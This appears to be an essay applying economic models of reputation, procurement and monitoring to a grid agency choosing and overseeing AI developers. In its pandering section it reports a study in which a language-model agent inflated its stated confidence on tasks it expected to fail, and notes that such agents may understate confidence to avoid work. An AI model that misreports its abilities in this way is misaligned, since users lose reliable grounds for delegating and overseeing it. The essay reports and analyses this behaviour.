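Consider a round in which outsiders doubted A, meaning that they put the chance of careful work below 90%. A committed developer would have been careful for certain. Under Bayes' rule, seeing careful work therefore multiplies the probability that A is committed by 1 divided by the chance they had given to careful work, which is more than 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. In the other rounds, careful work raises the probability or leaves it alone. After *k* doubtful rounds the probability is thus more than

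0.01 × (1 ÷ 0.9)ᵏ

A probability can't exceed 1, so *k* must be smaller than ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.9, which is 43.7. Outsiders can therefore doubt A in at most 43 rounds, however long the game lasts.

Milgrom and Roberts had already done a similar count for price wars. In their example, potential rivals stay away if they think a price war is at least 25% likely. If the prior that the firm always fights is one in a thousand, at most four rivals will ever challenge a firm that does. A prior of one in a million raises the limit to nine, and one in a billion to fourteen. These limits are far below 43 because a 25% chance of a price war is enough to deter a rival, whereas the customer wants 90% confidence.

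Whether 43 rounds is a lot depends on A's patience. Suppose a round in which outsiders trust A is worth 1 to it and a round in which they doubt it is worth nothing. If A values income in the next round at 99% of income now, and all 43 doubtful rounds come first, it gets 65% of what full trust from the start would have been worth. At 99.9%, it gets 96%. But with quarterly contracts, 43 rounds take almost eleven years, and a young company short of cash may not be able to wait that long for customers to trust it.

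The counting argument also depends on outsiders seeing careful work even in rounds when they doubt A. An agency that doubts A and doesn't hire it sees none of its work. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when the players move in turn, since different strategies may then look the same from outside. Developer B faces this problem because, even if it is committed to careful work, it may never get a contract in which to show it, and the agency's doubts could last forever.

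Another reason for the public to be cautious about this theorem is that it guarantees the developer a payoff but does not guarantee safety. A could be careful in every round and earn at least the bound, so whatever A actually does must be worth at least as much to it, and that might include cutting corners now and then. Three decades later, in *Equilibrium behaviors in repeated games*, Li and Pei (2021) took up the separate problem of how often a patient player behaves like the committed type.

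A may most want to be known for something other than careful work. The chain store wanted a reputation for ruinous price wars, which was good for the chain but bad for its rivals and probably for shoppers. An AI developer might profit most from a reputation for answering every competitor's release within a month, and the theorem would apply equally well to that reputation.

### When outsiders see conduct imperfectly

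The discussion so far has assumed that the agency can tell whether A was careful. In practice the agency mostly sees outcomes, and careful developers have accidents too. An opportunistic developer can therefore blame an accident on bad luck, and this excuse is most useful to developers with the best reputations.

Suppose the agency needs to be 90% sure that A is careful, and the incident rates are those used earlier, 2% a year for careful developers and 20% for careless ones. If the agency is currently 99% sure, one incident reduces its confidence to 91%, and it keeps hiring A. If it is only 92% sure, the same incident reduces its confidence to about 53%, and A loses the contract. A developer that is trusted very highly can therefore skip a precaution with little risk of losing its customers, because they will mostly blame bad luck if something goes wrong.

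An opportunist that keeps doing this will eventually have too many accidents for luck to explain. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that under imperfect monitoring of this kind, outsiders eventually learn what type they are dealing with, and play settles into an equilibrium of the game in which the type is known. Mailath calls this the temporary reputation result in *Reputation Effects* (2007).

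The theorem doesn't specify how long "eventually" is, and it could be a long time. With the same incident rates, a developer that cut corners every year would take about 15 years, on average, to lower the agency's confidence from 99% to 50%. An opportunist that cut corners only occasionally would keep its reputation longer.

The temporary reputation result is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's bound. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2015) surveys both results and explains that the bound still holds when the game begins but becomes irrelevant in the long run. A patient developer can earn nearly its Stackelberg payoff overall even if its reputation decays in some distant year, because payoffs that far off have little weight at the start. The bound therefore gives little assurance to an agency that first hires the developer in that year, perhaps because of the developer's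 long and distinguished record.

### The profit that honesty needs

The unravelling argument needs a known last contract to start from. Without one, A can have reason to be careful even if everyone knows it is an opportunist, but only if it earns a profit worth protecting. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made this argument about product quality in 1981. A customer who pays more than the bare cost of good work gives the seller a reason to stay honest, because the seller would lose that extra income by cheating.

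Suppose customers who discover misconduct leave for good. If next year's income is worth a fraction *d* of this year's to A, then A has reason to be careful when

detection probability × yearly profit × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ temptation

Suppose A could save 10 million by skipping tests. The table shows how much yearly profit A would need from careful work to have reason not to skip them.

| Value to A of next year's income | If customers always find out | If customers find out a quarter of the time |
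|---|---|---|
| 90% of this year's | 1.1 million | 4.4 million |
| 70% of this year's | 4.3 million | 17.1 million |

A might discount the future this steeply because it is short of money or expects a rival to overtake it. Kreps and Wilson found something similar in their model. If the chain store cares too little about future rounds, it gives way to the first rival, and a small suspicion that it is a natural fighter no longer keeps rivals out. They stay out only if they already think this is likely enough.

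An agency that bargains A down to the cost of careful work may therefore no longer be able to trust A to do the work carefully. Most public buyers would find this hard to accept, since they have to justify paying more than the lowest price. The agency could instead support reputation with monitoring, which raises the probability of detection. Raising that probability from a quarter to certainty cuts the necessary profit by three quarters in either row.

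Enough profit makes good conduct possible but doesn't ensure it. Milgrom and Roberts show that when a chain store faces an endless series of rivals, there is an equilibrium in which the chain threatens to fight every rival and all of them stay out. In another, every rival enters and the chain never fights, and there are countless others in between. Manea's lecture notes *Reputation* (2016) give the general result that when there is no doubt about players' types, a patient player can end up with any payoff above a certain minimum. So customers who expect careful work from A may get it, but customers who expect the worst stay away, which leaves A with no profit to protect. An agency can't tell from A's accounts alone which of these situations A is in.

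### When protecting a reputation makes conduct worse

A stronger desire for a good reputation can make A behave worse, although in the cases so far it has made A behave better or at least no worse. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki illustrated the problem in 2003 with a car mechanic who is afraid to recommend an expensive repair, even a necessary one, because dishonest mechanics routinely recommend them.

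The same could happen on the grid. Suppose half of all serious faults need a costly overnight shutdown and the rest need only a quick patch. An honest developer recommends whichever is right, and a dishonest one always recommends the shutdown because it can bill more hours. The agency thinks A is 80% likely to be honest. If A recommends a shutdown, the odds that it is honest fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67%. If A recommends a patch, the agency becomes certain A is honest.

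An agency that requires 70% confidence would fire A for a single piece of correct advice. A knows this, so even an honest A is tempted to recommend patching faults that need a shutdown. The agency can work this out too and may stop hiring A, since advice that is always "patch" isn't worth paying for. Both lose out, even though A is honest. *Reputation Effects* (2024), an MIT lecture on these models, lists such "pandering" incentives among the reasons for studying them.

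Developers that report near misses or take a system offline as a precaution could face a similar penalty if customers read these acts as signs of poor work. The agency can reduce the problem by learning to tell necessary shutdowns from unnecessary ones, but that takes expertise it may have hoped to do without by relying on reputation.

AI agents that report on their own abilities create a related difficulty. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) modelled an agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task. The user then either delegates the task or does it herself. The agent collects a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She learns from the results how able the agent is and whether it is honest or strategic.

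Over two rounds, there is no equilibrium in which the agent reports honestly and its reports affect what it earns. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute a failure to an honest mistake, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without harming its reputation for honesty. The agent may also understate its confidence to avoid the work, because the user sees no result from a task she didn't delegate. It does this only when the user already thinks honest agents are a minority.

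Arghal and colleagues then put a large language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success, so any exaggeration had to come from the incentives. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Over the whole game, this behaviour destroyed 68% of the gains from delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, so even a cleverer user couldn't have recovered that part by discounting them.

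A two-round game exaggerates the temptation to bluff, because a player's reputation can help it in at most one later round. Still, the model bluffed in nearly every situation the researchers tried, including those where its reputation was fragile. The agency would be unwise to assume that A's agents will report their doubts candidly just because A wants to keep its customers.

### Proving good intentions at a cost

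A developer that can't wait to build a record might try to prove itself at once by doing something a careless rival wouldn't. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, analyses AI companies in these terms. Polished statements prove little, as the example of the safety policy showed, but Rosenstock warns that signals that require large sacrifices might be incompatible with staying competitive.

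A costly signal works when it costs careless developers more than they would gain from looking careful. Suppose a good reputation is worth 10 million to any developer. Delaying a release for extra tests costs a careful developer 5 million, because it already has the staff and most of the results, and costs a careless one 15 million. Only the careful developer will delay, so the agency can tell them apart. If the market grows until a good reputation is worth 20 million, both will delay, and the agency can no longer tell them apart by the delay. Expense alone is therefore a poor guide, and the agency has to ask what the same act would have cost a careless developer.

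Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied the idea of costly signals to AI in 2023. For a buyer, the most useful distinction is between money a developer has already spent and money it could still lose. Anthropic's six-week delay belongs in the first category. Whatever the delay revealed about the company's character, those six weeks are gone however Anthropic behaves next year, so the delay restrains its later conduct only through the reputation it helped to build.

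Money that a developer still stands to lose can also deter it from cheating. Suppose A deposits a bond with a bank, which pays the agency if anyone proves that A broke its promise about permissions. If skipping tests saves A 10 million and A has a 25% chance of being caught, a bond of 40 million cancels the expected gain from skipping them. This holds even in the last quarter of the last contract, when reputation no longer deters A. A bond also works for Developer B, which has no record, provided B can raise the money.

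Anthropic's old pledge to pause looked like a commitment of this second kind, but the company had deposited nothing. It withdrew the pledge and lost only some goodwill. A bond held by an independent party would have been harder to withdraw, though someone would still have had to define a breach precisely enough for a bank to pay out.

### How people and simulated markets behave

The theory requires players to reason backwards through every remaining round and revise their beliefs exactly. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested it in a laboratory in 1988 with a lending game, in which a borrower could build a reputation for repaying a series of lenders. With practice, people played roughly as the theory predicts. Lending and repayment were common early in a series, and trust broke down towards the end. But the lenders behaved as though some borrowers who stood to gain financially from defaulting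 would repay anyway.

That extra trust resembles the small doubt that Kreps and Wilson had to assume. People seem to bring their own prior about human decency to the game, whatever the experimenter tells them. It is less certain that they would apply it to a company. The players could also learn how reputations end over many series, whereas an agency may see a developer abandon its good conduct only once, with much greater losses.

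There is no comparable experiment on AI developers, but *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which bad press is the only punishment. The paper opens with real cases of the press changing what companies do. For instance, after Vox reported that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed the clauses.

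In the simulation, AI companies choose between safe and unsafe products, and safe ones cost 0.1 more to make. A company earns 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product. The user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Some users adopt everything, some adopt nothing, and the rest follow the news. Free news is right half the time, while careful news is right 90% of the time and costs the user 0.1. Over time, strategies that earn more than average spread through each population.

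If every user followed the careful news, a safe company would earn 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.26, while an unsafe one would earn only 0.04, from users whom the news had misinformed. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to be safe. But once nearly all companies are safe, a user who adopts everything earns 0.4, while one who pays for careful news earns 0.26. Users stop paying for the news, unsafe companies find trusting customers again, and careful news becomes worth buying. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that the market often repeated this cycle indefinitely.

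It could also collapse. Of about 1.17 million starting points tested, 38.6% ended with every company making unsafe products and no user adopting any. In one comparison, a market that began with half its companies safe kept cycling, while one that began with 45% safe collapsed. Good conduct also broke down when careful news cost more than about 0.35 or safety more than about 0.25. Smaller simulated markets, where companies and users sometimes tried new strategies at random, could recover even when every company started out unsafe.

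The researchers chose these numbers for illustration, so they can't be used to predict how often real AI markets will fail. The cycle is more believable because it only requires that vigilance takes money or effort and seems unnecessary when things are going well. After several years without problems from Developer A, the grid agency would also be tempted to stop paying someone to look closely at the company, because it would seem like a waste of money.

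Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave out biased reporting and users who hear from several sources at once. They also count only harm to the user who adopts the product, but a blackout would mostly hurt households and businesses that never chose Developer A and can't punish it by switching to another developer. Unless the agency drops A on their behalf, or a court makes A compensate them, their losses give A no reason to run the tests.

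## When to choose a developer without a contest

The agency can threaten to drop Developer A only if it has another developer to hire, so before signing with A, it has to decide how seriously to consider Developer B. Hiring A on its record saves the cost of a contest, but the agency might miss a better developer.

In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) found the best rule for a buyer in roughly this position. In their model, someone has one thing to give, such as a research grant or a job with a fixed salary, and several candidates all want it. Each candidate knows how much the giver would gain by choosing that candidate, but the giver must pay for a check to find out. Neither side can use payments to influence the choice, which for the grid agency would mean that it has fixed the contract price in advance.

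The best rule is a favoured-agent rule, in which the agency picks a favourite and sets a threshold. If no rival claims to exceed the threshold, the agency gives the favourite the contract without checking anyone. Otherwise, it checks whichever candidate made the highest claim, including the favourite, and hires that candidate if the claim is true. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that no other arrangement does better on average, even one with many rounds of claims and checks.

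### Setting the threshold

Suppose the agency rates the value of a developer's work out of 10, counting both skill and care. Given A's record, it thinks A could rate anywhere from 6 to 10. It knows less about B, who could rate anywhere from 2 to 10. It considers every rating within each range equally likely, so the averages are 8 and 6. Checking either developer costs the equivalent of 0.5 points.

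The threshold depends on a number called *t\**, which solves

E(*t*) = E(max{*t*, *t\**}) − *c*

Here *t* is the favourite's value, *c* is the cost of a check, and E means the average. The left side is the agency's average payoff from hiring the favourite unchecked. The right side is its average payoff from paying for a check and then hiring the better of the favourite and a rival worth *t\**. The agency does equally well either way when the rival is worth *t\**, and it should pay for the check if the rival is worth more.

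For Developer A, *t\** is 8. If the agency checks A, half the time it finds that A's value is below 8 and takes the rival worth 8. The other half of the time it hires A, whose value then averages 9. The agency gets 8.5 on average, minus 0.5 for the check. That leaves 8, the same as it would get by hiring A unchecked.

The threshold is *t\** − *c*, or 7.5. The agency compares it with a rival's claimed value minus the cost of checking that rival, so B triggers a check only by claiming more than 8. B's value is 8 or less 75% of the time, and A then gets the contract unchecked. In the other 25% of cases, the agency checks the higher claim, and B wins three times out of four. Overall, B wins the contract about 19% of the time.

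| What the agency does | Average value after paying for checks |
|---|---|
| Hires A without considering B | 8.00 |
| Always checks whichever developer claims more | 7.83 |
| Favours A, and checks only if B claims more than 8 | 8.17 |
| Knows both values for free | 8.33 |

In this example, checking someone every time is worse than ignoring B, because considering B adds at most 0.33 and a check costs 0.5. The favoured-agent rule achieves half of that gain by checking only when B has something to offer. That is still only about 2% better than hiring A outright, so an agency that found the procedure itself expensive might reasonably skip it. The rule matters more when the favourite's lead is smaller.

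### Why nobody gains by lying

The rule can rely on developers' claims about themselves, which would normally be a bad idea, because neither developer gains by exaggerating. Suppose B is worth 7. If it says so, A gets the contract. If it claims 9 and A's own claim is lower, the agency checks B, finds that the claim is false, and hires A anyway. If B is worth 9, it can say so and pass the check. A gets the contract whatever it claims when B claims less than 8, and has to pass a check to win when B claims more.

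Honesty would remain a best choice even if each developer knew what the other had claimed. In *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) showed that, in this setting, the buyer can replace any rule that makes honesty a best choice on average with an equivalent rule that makes it a best choice whatever the rivals say, with the same expected spending on checks. But they note that this equivalence fails when checks are imperfect.

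Audits of AI developers are imperfect, since today's audits are better at catching mistakes than fraud. Ben-Porath and colleagues found that a rule close to theirs is still nearly the best when checks are nearly perfect. If checks reveal nothing, the agency should hire the developer with the highest average value, which is A. They describe the cases in between as more complex, and a real audit would probably be one of them.

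B also has nothing to lose by bluffing. A developer worth 7 that claims 9 ends up no worse off, but the agency has paid for a check. If B thinks the auditor might be careless, it has a reason to bluff. A fine for false claims would help deter this. Ben-Porath and colleagues showed that fines let the buyer check less often and also reduce the value a challenger has to claim. If the fine equaled the contract's value to the developer, the agency would have to check only half of the claims it now always checks, and B could challenge by claiming about 7.4 instead of 8.

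Some of what the agency wants to know can't be checked, such as whether B would admit to a breach that nobody else had noticed. Every developer will say that it would. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, the agency should ignore such statements and use its own average estimate, which for Developer A comes from that developer's record. So even a buyer that checks every claim it can has to rely on reputation for the rest.

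### Who gets to be the favourite

The agency should favour the developer with the highest *t\** − *c*. When every value in a range is equally likely, *t\** is easy to calculate:

*t\** = lowest value + √(2 × width of the range × *c*)

Developer A has a *t\** of 6 + √(2 × 4 × 0.5), or 8, and a score of 7.5. Developer B has a *t\** of 2 + √(2 × 8 × 0.5), or about 4.8, and a score of about 4.3.

A higher average improves this score, and so does a narrower range. A developer whose value was certain to be between 7 and 9 would score 7.9 and replace A as favourite, though both average 8, because the agency has less to learn by checking it. A good record therefore helps A by raising the agency's estimate and also by making the estimate more certain. Anything that made A's value less certain again, such as a capability jump, would lower its score. (The agency also has to know the ranges to begin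 with, though later researchers have adapted the rule for buyers who don't.)

The chance that a developer is brilliant doesn't help it become the favourite. Suppose B still had about a 35% chance of a value between 2 and 4.8, but otherwise could be worth anything up to 20. B's average value would then be 9.2, above A's 8, but A would still be the favourite. A brilliant B doesn't need to be the favourite, because it can claim a high value and pass the check. The favourite should be the developer the agency is happiest to hire without checking, even if another is more likely to win. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, the favourite wins only slightly more than 1% of the time.

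The rule also has drawbacks that don't show up in these averages. Ben-Porath and colleagues take each candidate's value as given, but developers can work harder or slack off. If A knows it will probably win whatever it does, it has less reason to improve. Rivals may also suspect that the agency picked its favourite for bad reasons. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that a government might sometimes have to treat all candidates alike to show it isn't biased, even when this costs more.

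### When it pays to be hard to check

Under this formula, A's score would rise if checking A became more expensive, because the agency would be less willing to check A and would lose less by making it the favourite. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that every candidate therefore has an incentive to make itself harder to check if doing so would make it the favourite.

Suppose A has a rival with the same range of 6 to 10. If checking either developer costs 0.5, their scores are equal and the agency can pick the favourite at random. The favourite then wins the contract 62.5% of the time and the other developer 37.5%. If A doubles the cost of checking it, its score rises from 7.5 to 7.8 and it is certain to be the favourite. The rival can respond by raising its own checking cost even further. If they continue until each check costs 2, no claim can clear the threshold, and the agency hires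 one of them without checking either. Its average result falls from 8.33 to 8.

Ben-Porath and colleagues' reasoning seems to apply to AI companies, although they weren't writing about them. AI developers largely decide how much access outsiders get to their models. A developer that refuses to share its logs, or that replaces its models before anyone has finished testing them, makes checks more expensive. It may have other reasons for doing so, such as protecting trade secrets, so secrecy doesn't prove that a developer is trying to become the default choice. But an agency that followed the formula mechanically would still reward the secrecy.

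Secrecy can't turn a weak candidate into the favourite, because no developer's score can exceed its average value. B's score could never go above 6, however secretive it became. B would do better to be open, because halving the cost of checking it would lower the claim it needs from 8 to 7.75. Established developers are therefore more likely than newcomers to gain from secrecy.

Ben-Porath and colleagues say that a buyer may have to modify the rule when candidates can influence the cost of checking them. The agency could calculate each developer's score using the cost of a check with a standard level of access, and refuse to favour any developer that wouldn't give that access. Developer A would then have no reason to hide things to become the favourite, and could still benefit from its record.

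### Searching when nobody makes useful claims

Sometimes developers can't tell the agency anything useful about themselves. B might not know how its agents would behave on a grid. The agency then has to find out for itself, which economists treat as a search problem.

In 1979 Martin Weitzman solved a version in which a searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a cost of opening it. A box's reservation value is the prize in hand that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping that prize and opening the box. The searcher should open boxes from highest to lowest reservation value, and stop when the best prize found so far beats the reservation value of every closed box.

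Weitzman assumed that the searcher can't take a box without opening it, but a buyer who trusts a supplier can choose that supplier without inspection. Doval (2014), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped the assumption and found that doing so can change both the best order of inspection and the best point to stop.

Her example is a student choosing between two schools. School A would be worth 1, 2 or 5 to him, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B would be worth 0 or 3, with equal probability. Each visit reduces his payoff by 0.25. If he had to visit a school before enrolling, he should visit A first, stop if it is worth 5, and otherwise visit B. This plan is worth about 2.56 on average. If he can enrol without visiting, he should visit B first. If B is worth 0, he can enrol at A without visiting it. If B is worth 3, he should visit A and choose the better school. This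 plan is worth about 2.63 on average.

The student leaves his fallback school until last because he may never have to inspect it. A grid agency that wants to test one of two developers might likewise test the newcomer, since it would be willing to hire A without a test. Many buyers would naturally test the leading candidate instead.

Doval gives each box a second number, the backup value. The searcher takes a box unopened if the best prize in hand is worth less than the box's backup value. The backup value is the same number as *t\** in the favoured-agent rule, although Doval's searcher gets no reports from the boxes. A's backup value is 8.

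The grid agency benefits from letting developers make claims. If B made no claim, the agency would have to pay 0.5 to find out whether B was better than A's average of 8. The expected gain would be only 0.25, so the agency should hire A without testing anyone and get 8. Under the favoured-agent rule it gets 8.17, because a weak B has no reason to ask for a check. Inviting challenges is therefore better than hiring A outright, provided the agency can make false claims unprofitable.

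### What another bidder is worth

The case for a contest gets stronger if the agency lets price vary instead of fixing it in advance, as assumed so far. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) compares a seller who bargains very well with one who cannot bargain but has attracted one more bidder. Under standard assumptions, the seller with the extra bidder makes more money.

They discuss sales, but their simplest example also works for a buyer. Suppose the grid job is worth 1 to the agency, and a developer's cost of doing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the agency deals only with A and has all the bargaining power, it does best by making a single final offer of 0.5. A accepts half the time, so the agency gains 0.25 on average. If the agency instead lets A and B underbid each other until one drops out, it pays the higher of their two costs, which averages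 two thirds, so it gains a third on average.

The general proof uses the idea of marginal revenue from the theory of monopoly. In this example, the corresponding figure for a developer with cost *k* is 1 − 2*k*, which averages zero. With one developer, the agency can get at most the average of the larger of 1 − 2*k* and zero, which is 0.25. With two bidders, it gets the average of the larger of their two figures, which is one third. A second figure that varies around zero is more useful than a fixed zero because the agency gets the larger of the two.

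The result requires the extra bidder to be "serious", Bulow and Klemperer's term, which here means able to do the job for no more than it's worth to the agency. If B is serious only with probability *p*, the two-bidder auction brings in *p* ÷ 3, which beats a perfect negotiation with A only when *p* is above 75%. An agency therefore gains almost nothing by inviting a bidder that obviously has no chance, just to say it held an auction. The result also requires the bidders to be alike before anyone learns their costs, and A and B aren't.

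Bidding is also expensive for the bidders. In later work, Bulow and Klemperer found that auctions are inefficient when entry is costly. If candidates instead come forward one at a time, later ones can see the early bids before deciding whether to pay for a bid of their own. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024) shows that when every bidder bears some costs whether it wins or not, a buyer can do best by favouring one bidder if avoiding duplicated costs matters more than always finding the best supplier. A month of unpaid repairs on a copy of the grid's software would be a cost of this kind.

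### When the lowest bid buys the worst work

Bulow and Klemperer's auction chooses on price, which is a poor guide when the agency can't judge the quality of what it is buying. *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (Manelli and Vincent, 1995) studies sellers who know their own quality when the buyer doesn't. It shows that auctions are then often inefficient, and that the buyer often does best by making take-it-or-leave-it offers to suppliers one at a time, in a set order.

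Suppose careful maintenance costs a developer 80 and is worth 160 to the agency, while careless maintenance costs 20 and is worth 40. The agency holds an auction in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. A careless developer can always underbid a careful one. If each bidder is equally likely to be careful or careless, attracting more bidders raises the chance that a careless one wins, from 75% with two bidders to 94% with four.

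Now suppose the agency thinks A is 80% likely to be careful and B 50%. In an auction, the agency gains 20 if both are careless and 80 if both are careful. If only one is careful, the agency loses 40, because it pays 80 for work worth 40. Its average gain is 14. If it skips the auction and offers A the job for 80, A accepts whether it is careful or careless, and the agency gains 56 on average. The same offer to B would gain only 20 on average, because B has a weaker reputation for being careful.

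A buyer can also hold an auction instead of making a direct offer. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, gives custom software as an example of a product whose stability may stay uncertain until long after the buyer signs the contract. He finds that under fairly mild conditions the best procedure is an auction that restricts the bids sellers can make. A minimum price, for instance, stops careless developers from winning simply by bidding low.

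If the agency can write quality into the contract and measure it, a contest looks better again. Asker and Cantillon found in *Procurement when Price and Quality Matter* that auctions that score both price and quality can capture much of the gain a buyer would get from the best possible procedure, while bargaining did less well. A grid agency could score the number of correct repairs, but it would find it much harder to score what a developer does when nobody is watching.

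Private owners seem to choose between these methods for similar reasons. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examined private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Owners negotiated almost half of the non-residential projects instead of putting them out to tender. The analysis suggests that auctions may work badly when projects are complex, the design is incomplete or few bidders are available. Auctions may also discourage contractors from discussing the design with the buyer, who then loses the benefit of their expertise.

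Maintaining a grid with AI agents fits that description closely. The agency can't foresee every fault, few companies could do the work, and the agency would want their advice before deciding the agents' permissions. However, Bajari and colleagues studied owners who spend their own money and can hire whomever they like. A public official with the same freedom could give the contract to a friend, which is one reason most rich countries require open tenders for large public contracts.

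### Finding out after the award

If the agency learns a developer's true value only after hiring it, the agency can still punish a false claim, for example by cancelling the contract or barring the developer from future ones. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk studied this case in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. They assume that the buyer can take away only part of what the winner gained, because the winner has already enjoyed some of it or a court might side with the winner.

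If the agency hires whoever makes the highest claim, every developer makes the highest possible claim and the agency does no better than choosing at random. A developer with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly, so it will risk the penalty for lying. To keep developers honest, the agency has to give those with low values a real chance of winning. If being found out costs a liar 40% of the contract's value, the agency must choose a developer that makes the lowest claim at least 60% as often as one that makes the highest.

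With many candidates, the best procedure is to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a certain level, add some of the others at random, and pick from the list by lot. Beyond a certain number, adding more candidates doesn't help the buyer. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk assume that the candidates look alike at the start, so the agency would have no A to favour. But their work helps explain why a contest based on AI developers' own safety claims would be close to useless if the penalties for lying were small.

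### Contests that reward cutting corners

A contest can also change how developers behave. The best-known argument that competition makes AI more dangerous comes from a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in the 2010s. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safety it has kept, the more likely a disaster is.

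Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and team A leads by 0.3 on a scale where full safety sets a team back by 1. Each team values winning safely at 1, a safe win by its rival at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. If A chooses safety level *s*, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster, B can overtake it only by dropping to just under *s* − 0.3. B then gets about *s* − 0.3 on average, compared with (1 − *e*) × *s* if it lets A win. B will overtake if *s* is greater than 0.3 ÷ *e*, so A can't be any safer than that without losing its lead.

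If each team thinks losing to the other is as bad as a disaster, *e* is 1 and A can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If they mind losing half as much, A can maintain 0.6. A larger lead also raises the level A can maintain. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and more hostility can each increase the danger. They also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

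A contract to maintain a grid isn't a race to build the first very powerful AI, and losing it would be far from a disaster for B. The model also leaves out buyers who care about safety. If the agency deducts points whenever an agent tries to reach an off-limits system, developers can't win simply by being reckless. The argument applies best to contests that score only capability, especially those with a running leaderboard that shows everyone how close their rivals are.

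The favoured-agent rule might reduce this pressure a little, because a developer that is well ahead doesn't have to match each new result from its rivals. But if being the favourite is valuable, developers may race to become it. An agency that chooses its favourite by the longest list of impressive releases would still be running a contest, without telling developers how it scores them.

### When buyers count past performance

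A buyer can combine a contest with reputation by counting past performance towards the score. Francesco Decarolis, Riccardo Pacini and Giancarlo Spagnolo studied a large Italian utility company that did this. The company had been awarding contracts on price alone. It then began to audit its contractors' work, turned the results into a rating, and announced that ratings would count in future auctions. Contractors' performance improved after the announcement, and the company didn't pay more overall.

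This is encouraging evidence for the grid agency, since it comes from real contracts and a similar kind of buyer. But the utility company's ratings came from its own inspections, and the contractors improved because they knew the company was checking their work and that the results would affect their income. The study therefore doesn't show that the company could have stopped inspecting. Faults in an AI developer's work may also be harder to see than faults in a building contractor's.

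Regulators often worry that counting past performance could shut out new firms. Jeffrey Butler, Enrica Carbone, Pierluigi Conzo and Giancarlo Spagnolo tested this in a laboratory experiment where people played suppliers competing for a series of contracts, and newcomers could challenge established firms. Some ways of rewarding past quality did discourage entry. But when newcomers started with a reasonably good score, quality rose, entry didn't fall, and the buyer paid no more.

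If the grid agency rated Developer B at zero for lack of a record, it would be treating missing information as evidence of bad work. A starting score near the average for new developers would be fairer and would keep B interested in bidding. However, a careless developer could exploit a generous score by closing after an incident and returning under a new name, so the agency should check who owns and runs a new company before giving it that score. The laboratory players could not return under new names, and none of them could cause a blackout.

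### How governments have bought frontier AI

The US government has mostly avoided having to choose one developer. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The problem Ben-Porath and colleagues describe arises because the buyer has only one thing to give and can't divide it. But a department that wants chatbots and experimental agents can buy from four companies and compare them in use. This keeps several challengers in business and gives the department a record of how each company behaves as a supplier.

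The grid agency can't easily copy this, because four sets of agents repairing the same software would interfere with one another. But it could give B a small, less important part of the network and see how B does before the main contract comes up again.

Federal buyers could learn almost nothing about the developers from their prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the US government, announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Anthropic made a similar $1 offer for Claude within days. Companies that charge $1 are hoping for later sales, and an auction on price can't separate a careful company from a careless one if both are willing to give the product away. A developer also has no profit to lose on such a contract, so any incentive to behave well has to come from the business it expects afterwards.

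Britain signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. They set out areas for cooperation but didn't commit the government to buying from either company. An agreement like this can make a company look like the natural choice when a contract comes up, even if the government didn't mean to favour it.

In February 2026 the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. Anthropic later received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, but the dispute was about who would decide how the government could use the models. A reputation for caution may therefore not help a developer win government contracts, because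 some buyers may object to the caution.

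## When to leave a trusted developer unchecked

Once the agency has hired Developer A, it must decide how much to keep spending on checks. A's record is good, and every audit costs money and takes engineers away from the grid. But A may have earned that record only because it expected to be checked. Banks face a similar problem with borrowers, and the economist Douglas Diamond worked out when a lender can safely stop monitoring them.

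### How borrowers earn the right to go unwatched

Diamond (1991), in *Monitoring and Reputation*, studied firms that borrow repeatedly. A firm can borrow from a bank, which pays to monitor how the firm uses the money, or sell debt directly to investors, who see only its public record. If enough firms are tempted to misuse the money, new firms start with a bank, and those that keep repaying can later borrow without being monitored.

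Some borrowers in his model have only safe projects, some have only bad gambles, and some can choose between the two. Lenders can't tell them apart at first. Only borrowers with a choice can respond to incentives. Developer A is like them if it can either test each repair or skip the tests. Skipping tests is also a gamble that usually succeeds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | What the safe project returns, for certain | 1.2 |
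| *B* | What the gamble returns if it succeeds | 1.6 |
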